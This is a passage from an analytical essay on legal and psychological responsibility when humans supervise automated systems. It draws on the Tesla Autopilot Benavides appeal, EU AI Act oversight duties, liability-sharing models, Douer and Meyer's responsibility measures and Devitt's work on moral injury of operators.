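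The argument is persuasive about braking for objects outside the lane, because that could make a car stop for dangers that aren't there. It is less persuasive about the block on unsuitable roads, because the 45 mph limit shows that the car could already tell what kind of road it was on. Tesla also already had strikeouts and could have made them last longer than a stop at the roadside. The NTSB had recommended this kind of safeguard before McGee bought his car, so a juror would not need hindsight to think of it.

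The appeal also concerns punitive damages. Florida caps them in most cases at three times the compensatory damages. Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. Tesla and the Chamber would apply it to the $42.57 million that Tesla owes, which allows $127.71 million. They point out that under Bloom's method, a company 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. They also argue that the US Constitution limits the award to about the same amount as the compensation, and that a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages altogether in a similar Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner* (2025).

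| If the appeals court... | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| Upholds the judgment | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Applies the cap to Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Limits punishment to the amount of compensation | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| Removes punitive damages | None | $42.6 million |
| Finds Tesla not liable | None | Nothing |

If Tesla is right about the cap, the percentage of fault given to the driver would therefore affect the maker's punitive damages as well as its share of the compensation. A defender of Bloom's method could reply that punitive damages concern how badly the company behaved, and that someone else's bad behavior doesn't change this.

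In September 2026 the plaintiffs told the appeals court that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Autopilot's defects led to the crash and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still open on 9 November, when Curley (2026) described Tesla's latest filing in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*.

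### What the employer pays

McGee was driving for himself, but most operators in this field are at work. Because an employer is vicariously liable for its staff, how fault is divided between them often makes no difference to the injured person. Suppose a jury finds a radiologist 30% at fault, the hospital that employs them 30% and the software maker 40%, for a loss of $1 million. The hospital pays both its own $300,000 and the radiologist's share.

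This protection covers only wrongs closely connected with the job. In a 2020 case, the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable when an employee with a grudge published his colleagues' payroll data. The protection may also not cover independent contractors. Many American radiologists work for separate practices, so the hospital that chose the software may not be liable for their mistakes.

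In theory, an English employer that pays damages for an employee's negligence can recover the money from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurers compensated the father and then successfully sued the son in the company's name. The decision caused such an outcry that insurers agreed not to bring such claims except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct.

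The 30% still matters to the radiologist because, in the United States, anyone who pays a malpractice claim on a named doctor's behalf must report it to a federal database, which hospitals check before they let a doctor practise there. A criminal conviction or a suspended licence can't be passed to an employer.

### European duties on makers and employers

European law now sets out in advance what organisations owe the people who supervise AI. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article also requires providers to supply the system in a way that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias.

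Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Breaking either article can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two.

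These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states backed later dates. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Article 26 could help the radiologist show that her hospital should have trained her and given her time to disagree with the software. Article 14 may require more than design can achieve, since even experts become complacent. The Act also doesn't give an injured patient a right to compensation. A proposed AI liability directive would have made it easier to sue over an operator's or company's fault, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

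The revised Product Liability Directive does provide compensation. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so the maker can be strictly liable for defects. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, and the directive's preamble says this can include a lapse of concentration. The preamble also says that warnings can't by themselves make a defective product safe. Both points would have weakened Tesla's defence.

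Under the directive, if a defect and a mistake by a third party, such as the operator, together injure someone, the maker still owes the victim full compensation but can try to recover part of it from the third party. A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was careless. A bystander who lost $10 million after being hit by a defective car could therefore claim all of it from the maker, even if the driver was 67% at fault. In Florida, the bystander could claim only $3.3 million from the maker. But the bystander would first have to prove that the car was defective, and a product can make a mistake without being defective, as when a cancer detector misses one tumour.

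### Keeping a human in the loop to take the blame

Requiring human oversight can also create a crumple zone, because it guarantees a person to blame. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what the human is for. They list nine roles, including correcting errors, taking over when the system breaks down, explaining its decisions, slowing it down and preserving jobs. Another is accountability, which means being the person who can be held liable or censured.

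A radiologist needs time, training and the power to overrule the software if she is to correct errors, but she only needs to sign to absorb liability. A company that wants someone to absorb liability can therefore claim, while spending very little, that she is there to correct errors. Crootof and her co-authors want regulators to state which role they intend the human to fill and to require the working conditions that role needs.

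Elish describes a 2015 Tesla proposal under which cars would change lanes by themselves only after the driver touched the turn signal. The touch might prompt a glance in the mirror, but this small action would also make the driver the person who decided to change lanes.

It is much harder to prove that a company put someone in a role to escape liability. Elish accepts that crumple zones can arise by accident, and a hospital that adds a human check may sincerely expect it to work. An adjudicator doesn't need to settle the motive, and can judge the role by asking, as Chiodo and colleagues do, whether the person's answers could change the result.

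### An economic model of shared liability

If liability falls entirely on operators, makers may have less reason to improve their systems. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, use a mathematical model to find out when this happens. In the model, a maker chooses an AI system's accuracy and price, and a user decides whether to buy it and how much effort to put into her own judgement. A wrong decision harms a third party, and the law divides the damages between maker and user.

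When users know how accurate the system is, they should bear all the liability. This gives them a strong reason to be careful. It also makes them willing to pay more for a system that makes fewer errors, so the maker profits from accuracy.

This fails when users overestimate the system, which is how the model represents automation bias. In a simplified example with invented numbers, each error costs $1 million, and a maker could cut the error rate from 2% to 1% for $4,000 per use. The improvement is worthwhile because it would save $10,000 per use. But users believe the rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, so they think it would save only $1,000 and won't pay more than that. The maker therefore doesn't make the improvement.

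Now let the maker bear a share *s* of the liability. The improvement saves it that share of the true $10,000, and it can raise the price by the users' remaining share of the $1,000 they expect to save:

*s* × $10,000 + (1 − *s*) × $1,000

This exceeds $4,000 when *s* is more than one third, so a maker facing half of the liability would improve the system, while one facing a third or less would leave it as it was.

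Sharing liability can also make users more careful under certain conditions, because the system's accuracy and the user's effort are linked. Without that link, users would expect less liability and might relax. In the model, some biased users overvalue extra accuracy, which leads makers to provide too much of it.

Obidzinski and Oytana assume that the maker and the user can each pay whatever they owe, but few drivers could pay McGee's $86 million share. The two cite Hay and Spier, who found that when consumers can't pay in full, it may be best for the manufacturer to cover the rest. The model also assumes that courts can't observe how much effort a user made, so it applies poorly to a case like McGee's, in which the car recorded his inattention. Nobody has tested its predictions on real makers and users.

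### The case for holding operators to account

There are good reasons to hold the person using a system responsible, even when its faults are fully known. Elish thinks it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because a machine can't answer to society for what it does. But Elish objects to holding only the operator accountable, since designers and managers are human too.

Operators can often prevent harm that nobody else can. Both sides in *Benavides* agreed that in the last five seconds before the crash, McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid it. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a Tesla driver in Texas overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator fully and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. If makers had to pay for every accident of this kind, they might take control away from drivers, including those who would have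 used it well.

Responsibility can also protect an operator's authority. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and give the pilot the final say over how it flies. A radiologist who must answer for a report has a strong argument for being allowed to overrule the software. If only the hospital and the maker were responsible, they would have a reason to stop her from overruling it.

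Blame is more likely to improve conduct that people choose. It can hardly stop attention from drifting after hours of watching a reliable machine, because people don't choose to let it drift. McGee dropped his phone in a momentary lapse, but he had also chosen to speed and had repeatedly chosen to restart Autopilot after it locked him out for not paying attention.

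## What the operator experienced and what outsiders conclude

After a missed tumour, a radiologist may feel that she failed the patient. Her managers may hold her fully responsible, while the hospital's records show that she almost never changed the software's output. These accounts are compatible because her own sense of responsibility, the responsibility others assign to her and her contribution to the result are different quantities. Researchers have measured all three, sometimes for the same piece of work.

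### How much the operator contributed

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a formula for causal responsibility, the extent to which a person's contribution produced the outcome. The formula depends on how well someone who knew the machine's output could predict the final action. The operator added nothing if that person could always predict it, and alone determined the action if the output didn't help at all.

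The formula measures uncertainty by entropy, a quantity from information theory. If the possible results have probabilities *p*, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1, and a toss with a certain result has an entropy of 0. With Z for the final action and Y for the machine's output, the operator's share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains about the human's action, Z, once the machine's output, Y, is known. It equals the joint entropy of Z and Y minus H(Y). Some of the pair's later papers contain a misprint at this step, with the entropy of the human's action subtracted instead.

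Suppose that software calls half of all scans clear and half suspicious, and that a radiologist agrees with it 90% of the time in both groups. For someone who knows the software's answer, the remaining uncertainty about her report is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 ≈ 0.47

Her own reports also split evenly between clear and suspicious, so H(Z) is 1 and her share is 0.47. Other rates of agreement give these scores:

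| How often she agrees with the software | Score |
|---|---|
| Always | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| Never | 0 |

A radiologist who always reports the opposite of the software's answer scores 0, because its answer predicts hers perfectly.

The score does not measure care, because random disagreement raises it as much as good judgement does. In the hypothetical hospital whose software flagged 1,800 of 10,000 head scans, the careful radiologist dismissed 945 flags, of which 90 were real bleeds. If she accepted every scan the software cleared, her score is 0.43. A colleague who also did so, but dismissed 945 flags at random, would get the same score and dismiss about 470 real bleeds.

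The score is also an average over many cases, so it cannot show who caused a particular outcome. Douer and Meyer contrast it with an older measure that psychologists use for single events, which gives each person a responsibility of 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes that would make the person's choice decisive. If three readers all clear a scan and the majority decides, one of the other two would have to change their mind before the first reader's choice mattered, so N is 1 and the first reader's responsibility is one half. The radiologist who dismissed the box on the left lung decided the report alone, so N is 0 and her responsibility is 1, even if she agreed with the software on 99% of her other scans. An adjudicator judging one scan needs the single-event measure, while the long-run score is more useful for judging the job her hospital gave her.

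Douer and Meyer use their formula to question laws and policies that simply require a human to be involved. They model an autonomous weapon that picks out targets and an ideal operator who knows its accuracy and uses its output as well as possible. Once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share falls below 20%. In their model, the share is the same whether the weapon needs the operator's approval for each attack or attacks unless the operator cancels. The model ignores time, though, and an operator with two seconds to cancel is worse off than one whose approval the weapon must wait for.

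The human's share in the decision can rise again if the machine's makers and its user weigh misses and false alarms differently. If a cancer detector's threshold is set low enough to catch almost every tumour, it produces so many false alarms that even a mediocre radiologist has to decide for herself.

### What operators feel they contributed

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students played a factory inspector who sorted good items from defective ones by the height of a rectangle on a screen. The heights of good and defective items overlapped, and a red or green light showed how an automated system had classified each item. Students whose items were harder to tell apart could expect to be right about 69% of the time by eye, and those whose items were easier about 87%. Each student worked with one system that was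 right 69% of the time and another that was right 87% of the time, and afterwards rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Student's accuracy by eye | System's accuracy | Share for an ideal user | Actual share | Student's own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The students' ratings rose and fell with their actual share, so they had a reasonable idea of when they mattered. The less accurate students with the better system contributed almost four times as much as an ideal user would have. Their performance with the system was equivalent to being right about 84% of the time, which was worse than if they had simply followed the light. Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated themselves.

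The system's apparent quality influenced the ratings more than the student's actual contribution did. So an operator who tells an inquiry "I was only following the software" may be describing the software's reputation more than their own conduct. The questions were about reliance on the system, and nobody was harmed, so the ratings don't show whether a student would have felt guilty about a bad result.

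Psychologists have also tried to measure the sense of agency, a person's feeling of having caused an action and its result, without asking people about it. They use an illusion called intentional binding. When people press a button by choice and a tone follows, they judge the gap between the two to be shorter than it was, but after an involuntary movement they judge it to be longer. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) applied this to an aircraft supervision task. When an alarm warned of a conflict between aircraft, participants chose a new heading, entered it and pressed a button to carry it out. The researchers automated these steps to four different degrees. According to *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, the gap between the button press and the signal of success seemed longer to participants as the level of automation rose.

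#### Instructions to a computer

People increasingly tell a computer what they want and leave it to act. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, used a simple game to test how this feels. In some rounds, participants pressed the left or right arrow key, a synthetic voice repeated the direction, and a ghost on the screen moved that way to win or lose ten points. In others, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked the direction at random.

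After adjustment for the length of each gap, the 47 participants in the analysis underestimated the time between their key press and the voice by about 42 milliseconds, which suggests that they felt they had caused the voice. They didn't underestimate the time between the voice and the ghost's movement, so they showed no immediate feeling of having caused the movement. This was true whether or not they had chosen the direction. But when the researchers asked them after each set of 18 rounds how much they had caused the movement, those who had chosen the direction mostly took responsibility for it, and those who had pressed the space bar mostly did not.

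An earlier study, which Didion and colleagues adapted for their first experiment, found that the feeling was also missing when one person gave the signal and another person acted on it, so the effect is not limited to machines. Participants who could choose went for the points more than 99% of the time, and the computer always did as they asked, so nobody had to judge their responsibility for a harm they hadn't wanted, which is the situation that matters most to an inquiry.

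There is also some doubt about how well the illusion measures sense of agency. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found that the illusion matched people's reported sense of agency when they worked with another person but not with a computer. A result based on the illusion alone is therefore weak evidence of how much agency people feel when they work with AI.

Studies that ask people directly mostly find that they feel less responsible when an AI does more. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), military cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk to others nearby. The cadets reported less responsibility when they worked with either of two AI systems, although an indirect measure of agency rose in the morally difficult decisions. In *AI involvement scenarios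 and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read one of three versions of a legal decision. As the AI's involvement rose from low to high, the average sense of control fell from 5.07 to 3.32 on a seven-point scale, and the responsibility participants assigned to the human fell from 5.56 to 3.87. But the versions with more AI involvement also described a human with less authority, so participants may partly have repeated what they had read.

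The design of the software also affects how much control people feel they have. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) compared three ways of replying to formal emails. People felt much less agency and control when an AI asked them questions and wrote the reply from their answers than when they wrote it alone or gave the AI their own prompts. Judging from the test statistics, the study had only about a dozen participants. An employer who chooses this kind of software may make staff feel less responsible for what is sent under their names.

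An adjudicator should not treat any of these feelings as a measure of what the operator did. *Rethinking personhood and agency* summarises wider research showing that people can feel in control when they are not, and can lack that feeling when they play a central part in causing an event.

### How outsiders rate the same work

In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020), 30 pairs of engineering students did the rectangle task. One student, the actor, made the decisions while the other, the observer, sat behind and saw every rectangle, signal, decision and score. Every actor had the harder rectangles, and each pair worked with both systems. The actor and observer then separately rated the actor's contribution from 1 to 7.

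| System | Actor's actual share | Actor's rating | Observer's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| As accurate as the actor | 81% | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| More accurate than the actor | 49% | 2.5 | 3.1 |

Both groups understood that the actor contributed less with the better system, and their ratings did not differ overall. But the actors' ratings were 2.0 points lower with the better system and the observers' only 1.1 points lower, so the observers made less allowance for a machine that did most of the work. When the students compared the two systems at the end, the actors said they had relied much more on the better one, while the observers thought the actors had relied on it only slightly more.

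The actors were also biased, rating their own ability above that of the weaker system even though it was exactly as accurate as they were. An operator who blames a poor system may sincerely believe that it made more of the mistakes and still be wrong.

Douer and Meyer link the observers' ratings to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character or ability and overlook their circumstances. The error was mild here, perhaps because the observers, unlike managers who hear about a single failure, watched all the work and had nothing at stake.

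#### A false alarm in a dairy

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the formula to a cheese factory in Israel that stores milk in 30 containers. When a sensor reports that a container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports a full container as empty. If the operator trusts it, the detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. The operator can instead walk to the container, climb a ladder and look inside. That takes 15 minutes, and if the container is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels.

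Almost all the alarms are true. The operators thought they could tell from memory, about nine times in ten, whether a container was full. But when an alarm sounds and the operator believes the container is full, the chance that it is empty is still 99.8%. Flushing it in that case has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for the walk. The best policy is to obey every alarm, so the operator's score is 0.

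The researchers described three incidents to five people at the factory and asked how responsible the operator was for the loss.

| Incident | Control-room operator's answer | Other employees' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Operator obeyed a false alarm; loss of 10,000 shekels | Low responsibility | Shift supervisor, finance chief, quality manager and production worker: full or nearly full |
| Operator obeyed a more plausible false alarm; loss of 2,000 shekels | Low responsibility | Supervisor, finance chief and quality manager: partial; production worker: full |
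| Operator checked an alarm that proved true; loss of 750 shekels | Low responsibility | Quality manager: low; supervisor, finance chief and production worker: still responsible for the delay |

These are the opinions of five people, and the researchers call them anecdotal. Still, they show that a control-room operator can be blamed whichever choice they make. Some colleagues blamed the operator for obeying the alarm and also for checking it, even though most of them thought checking was right.

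The managers had a better argument about the first incident than the score of 0 suggests. The supervisor had filled that container half an hour before the alarm, and a full container usually lasts four hours. By the factory's average costs, the walk is worthwhile once the chance of a false alarm passes about 13%, and the chance might well be higher than that so soon after a refill. The operator did not know about the refill but, as the managers pointed out, could have called the supervisor. The formula gave the operator no responsibility partly because it covered the average alarm and only two choices, obeying or climbing the ladder. An adjudicator who uses such a score needs to know which options and facts went into it.

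#### Blame despite sympathy

Outsiders can understand an operator's difficulty and still blame them. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* had members of the public rate, from 0 to 100, how responsible a driver, her automated car and its manufacturer were for an accident. Participants also rated how aware of the situation she would be and whether she could take control in time. They recognised that the automation had made her less able to avoid the crash, but still gave her most of the responsibility. A defence expert who proves only that takeovers are difficult may therefore shift little blame. Avery's explanation, which did shift blame, also faulted the system's design.

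The experiments disagree about how differently people judge their own responsibility and other people's. In the bank experiments, Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants rated their own responsibility about nine points lower than an employee's. The dairy paper reports a similar gap, and reports that the earlier rectangle experiment found one too. But the published account of that experiment reports that students rated another person's responsibility much as they rated their own, once the researchers had put the answers on a common scale. One possible explanation is that the gap widens when outsiders hear about one failure and have no record of the actor's other decisions. To test this, researchers could show some observers all 100 of an actor's decisions and others only one costly mistake.

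### Too little responsibility and too much

Devitt examines what these mismatches do to operators, mainly in the armed forces. Militaries tend to blame civilian deaths on a few "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make decisions in war. Devitt adds the "cooked" apple, a good soldier whom the organisation has put in a situation where nobody could decide well. Such a soldier may stop feeling responsible, or feel far more responsible than their part in events justifies. Following Aristotle, Devitt places the right attitude, moral engagement, between these extremes.

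A disengaged operator may see everything on the screen without working out what it means for the decision. Devitt thinks AI systems that talk like people make this more likely, because their fluent explanations can persuade an operator to agree without much thought. People may also treat a human-like system as an agent in its own right and blame it when things go wrong.

Moral injury is the psychological harm that people suffer when they feel ethically compromised by their own actions or those of the organisation they served. Devitt describes two ways working with AI could cause it. An "extreme moral witness" watches a target closely enough to feel the person's humanity, perhaps because the law requires careful observation, and then takes part in killing them. The blame that comes with a moral crumple zone can also cause moral injury to an operator.

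A 2019 air force study found post-traumatic stress disorder in 6.15% of remote pilots, and drone crews report more psychiatric symptoms than pilots of crewed aircraft. Most remote pilots develop neither the disorder nor moral injury. None of this research isolates the effect of AI, and *Conscientious Centaurs* notes that there has been little research on how autonomous weapons affect the people who use them. Devitt's account of moral injury from AI is a reasonable but untested prediction.

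Devitt's military example of a crumple zone did not involve AI either. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Its targeting system had pointed the crew to an empty field, and they chose the hospital because it was nearby and seemed to fit the description of their target. The military punished 12 of the 16 personnel involved, through measures such as removal from command, letters of reprimand and retraining. The charity asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible and never received an answer. Devitt objects that nobody at a higher level took responsibility for the technical systems behind the attack. The people punished included a general, however, so the blame did not fall on the crew alone.

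Moral injury can leave operators feeling guilty about harm that was not their fault, so their guilt is weak evidence against them. Williams's lorry driver, who killed a child through bad luck, would probably feel dreadful, and people would think less of him if he didn't. An adjudicator who treats remorse as an admission will be hardest on the most conscientious operators. Professional tribunals can properly consider remorse because it bears on whether someone will practise safely in future. But a doctor who blames herself for the software's faults has misunderstood the event as much as one who blames the software for her own mistakes.

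Militaries could use AI to protect operators, for example by limiting how long each person sees disturbing images or by sharing the images among a team. An operator who sees less may know less, and if a team shared the images, a later inquiry would have to establish which member saw the children. Devitt leaves each country to decide how much of the harm operators should witness, but thinks it negligent to build a system without considering the question. An inquiry into a strike could therefore ask whether the military had set a standard and whether the operators' screens met it.

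### Devitt's interview questions

Devitt extends the critical decision method, an interview technique from human factors, to find out what operators experience. The interviewer asks someone to recount a difficult event, then goes back over each point where they had to make a decision. Devitt adds questions about agency and autonomy, capability, and responsibility.

The questions follow the same order under each heading. For example, the interviewer asks the operator to describe their sense of agency, then to say at which decision points they felt free to apply their own considerations and at which they did not. If the feeling was strong at some point, the interviewer asks what in the process affected it. If it disappeared, the interviewer asks exactly when, and finally which features influenced it. For capability, the operator is asked to include skills, knowledge and abilities. Only under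 responsibility does the interviewer also ask how the operator worked out who, or what system, was responsible at each point.

An inquiry into the missed tumour could put these questions to the radiologist and compare her answers with other evidence.

| Heading | Question for the radiologist | Possible answer | Evidence to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | When did you stop feeling free to use your own judgement? | Once the week's follow-up examinations had run out | Whether she dismissed more flags after the quota was full than before |
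| Capability | When did you feel unable to decide? | When she wanted the patient's older images and had no time to open them | Loading times, the length of her list and the images she opened on other scans |
| Responsibility | How did you work out who was responsible for the flag? | She assumed that a second reader would see every scan she dismissed | The hospital's written rules and what its trainers told staff |

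Devitt designed the questions mainly for organisations to use before they put a system into service, to reveal gaps in training and points where operators lose their sense of responsibility. The answers might also help predict how a later review would allocate blame. If several radiologists had told their hospital in such interviews that they dismissed flags when the quota was full, a patient's lawyer could use the answers to show that the hospital knew of the danger. That might discourage hospitals from asking, but a hospital that asked and then fixed the problem would be in a much better position than one that never asked.

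After an accident, an investigator should first reconstruct the sequence of events from the records, because operators can describe only the decision points they noticed. If the Tempe test driver had been asked to list hers, she would probably have left out the one-second braking delay, because she had no signal that it had begun. An omission like this may mean that the system gave no sign of the decision point or that the operator wasn't paying attention, and the records can help show which.

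It is useful to ask the same questions of colleagues who worked with the same system and had no accident. If 15 of 20 radiologists say they felt unable to disagree with the software after a certain hour, the cause probably lies in how the hospital organised the shift. If only the defendant says so, her lawyer has a harder case. The colleagues have less reason than the defendant to protect themselves, though they may want to protect her or please their employer.

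Devitt recommends combining the interviews with established tests of situational awareness, an operator's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. In one of these tests, the examiner freezes a simulation and asks the operator what is going on. An inquiry could adapt this by putting other operators through a simulation of the accident and freezing it at the moment when the defendant made the decision.

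### How far to trust the answers

All of this depends on the operator's memory. An operator who knows how events ended is open to hindsight bias and may "remember" a doubt that came only afterwards. Operators can also misreport facts in good faith, as the crew of the USS *Vincennes* did. Their answers about feelings can be just as unreliable. The players in Didion and colleagues' game judged that they had caused a movement, although the indirect measure showed no feeling of having caused it at the time. Their instruction had caused it, but they may have worked this out when the researchers asked, and an operator in an interview may do the same.

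An operator's account can overstate or understate their responsibility. The actors in the rectangle task overrated themselves compared with an equally good system, and an operator who expects to be prosecuted has a reason to blame the machine. An operator with moral injury may instead claim too much responsibility. Both confessions and excuses therefore need checking, particularly confessions that would benefit the employer.

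How much the operator's account matters depends on the legal question. In a negligence claim, it matters little whether the radiologist felt free or responsible, but her account is still useful for facts that other evidence can confirm, such as the quota. A charge of recklessness depends much more on her account, because often only the defendant can say whether she was aware of the risk. A defendant facing that charge also has the strongest reason to slant her account.

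Investigators who do not assign liability are more likely to get a frank answer. International rules on air accidents restrict the release of witness statements for other purposes, partly so that crews will keep talking to investigators. An interviewer can also reduce some of the errors by taking the operator's account early, before showing them the log, and then asking again once they have seen it. Keeping both accounts lets an adjudicator see what the operator remembered unaided and what they worked out from the record.

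Evidence recorded at the time of the decision is better still. Devitt discusses an AI platform for defence that Palantir markets as keeping a secure digital record of what operators and the AI do. Such a record can show that an officer approved a target after 20 seconds. It can't show whether the officer felt able to refuse, unless the system also gave the officer a way to record this, such as a button marked "unable to verify". If the officer had used that button on earlier targets and commanders had approved the strikes anyway, the inquiry would have evidence about the officer's freedom to decide that didn't depend on anyone's memory.
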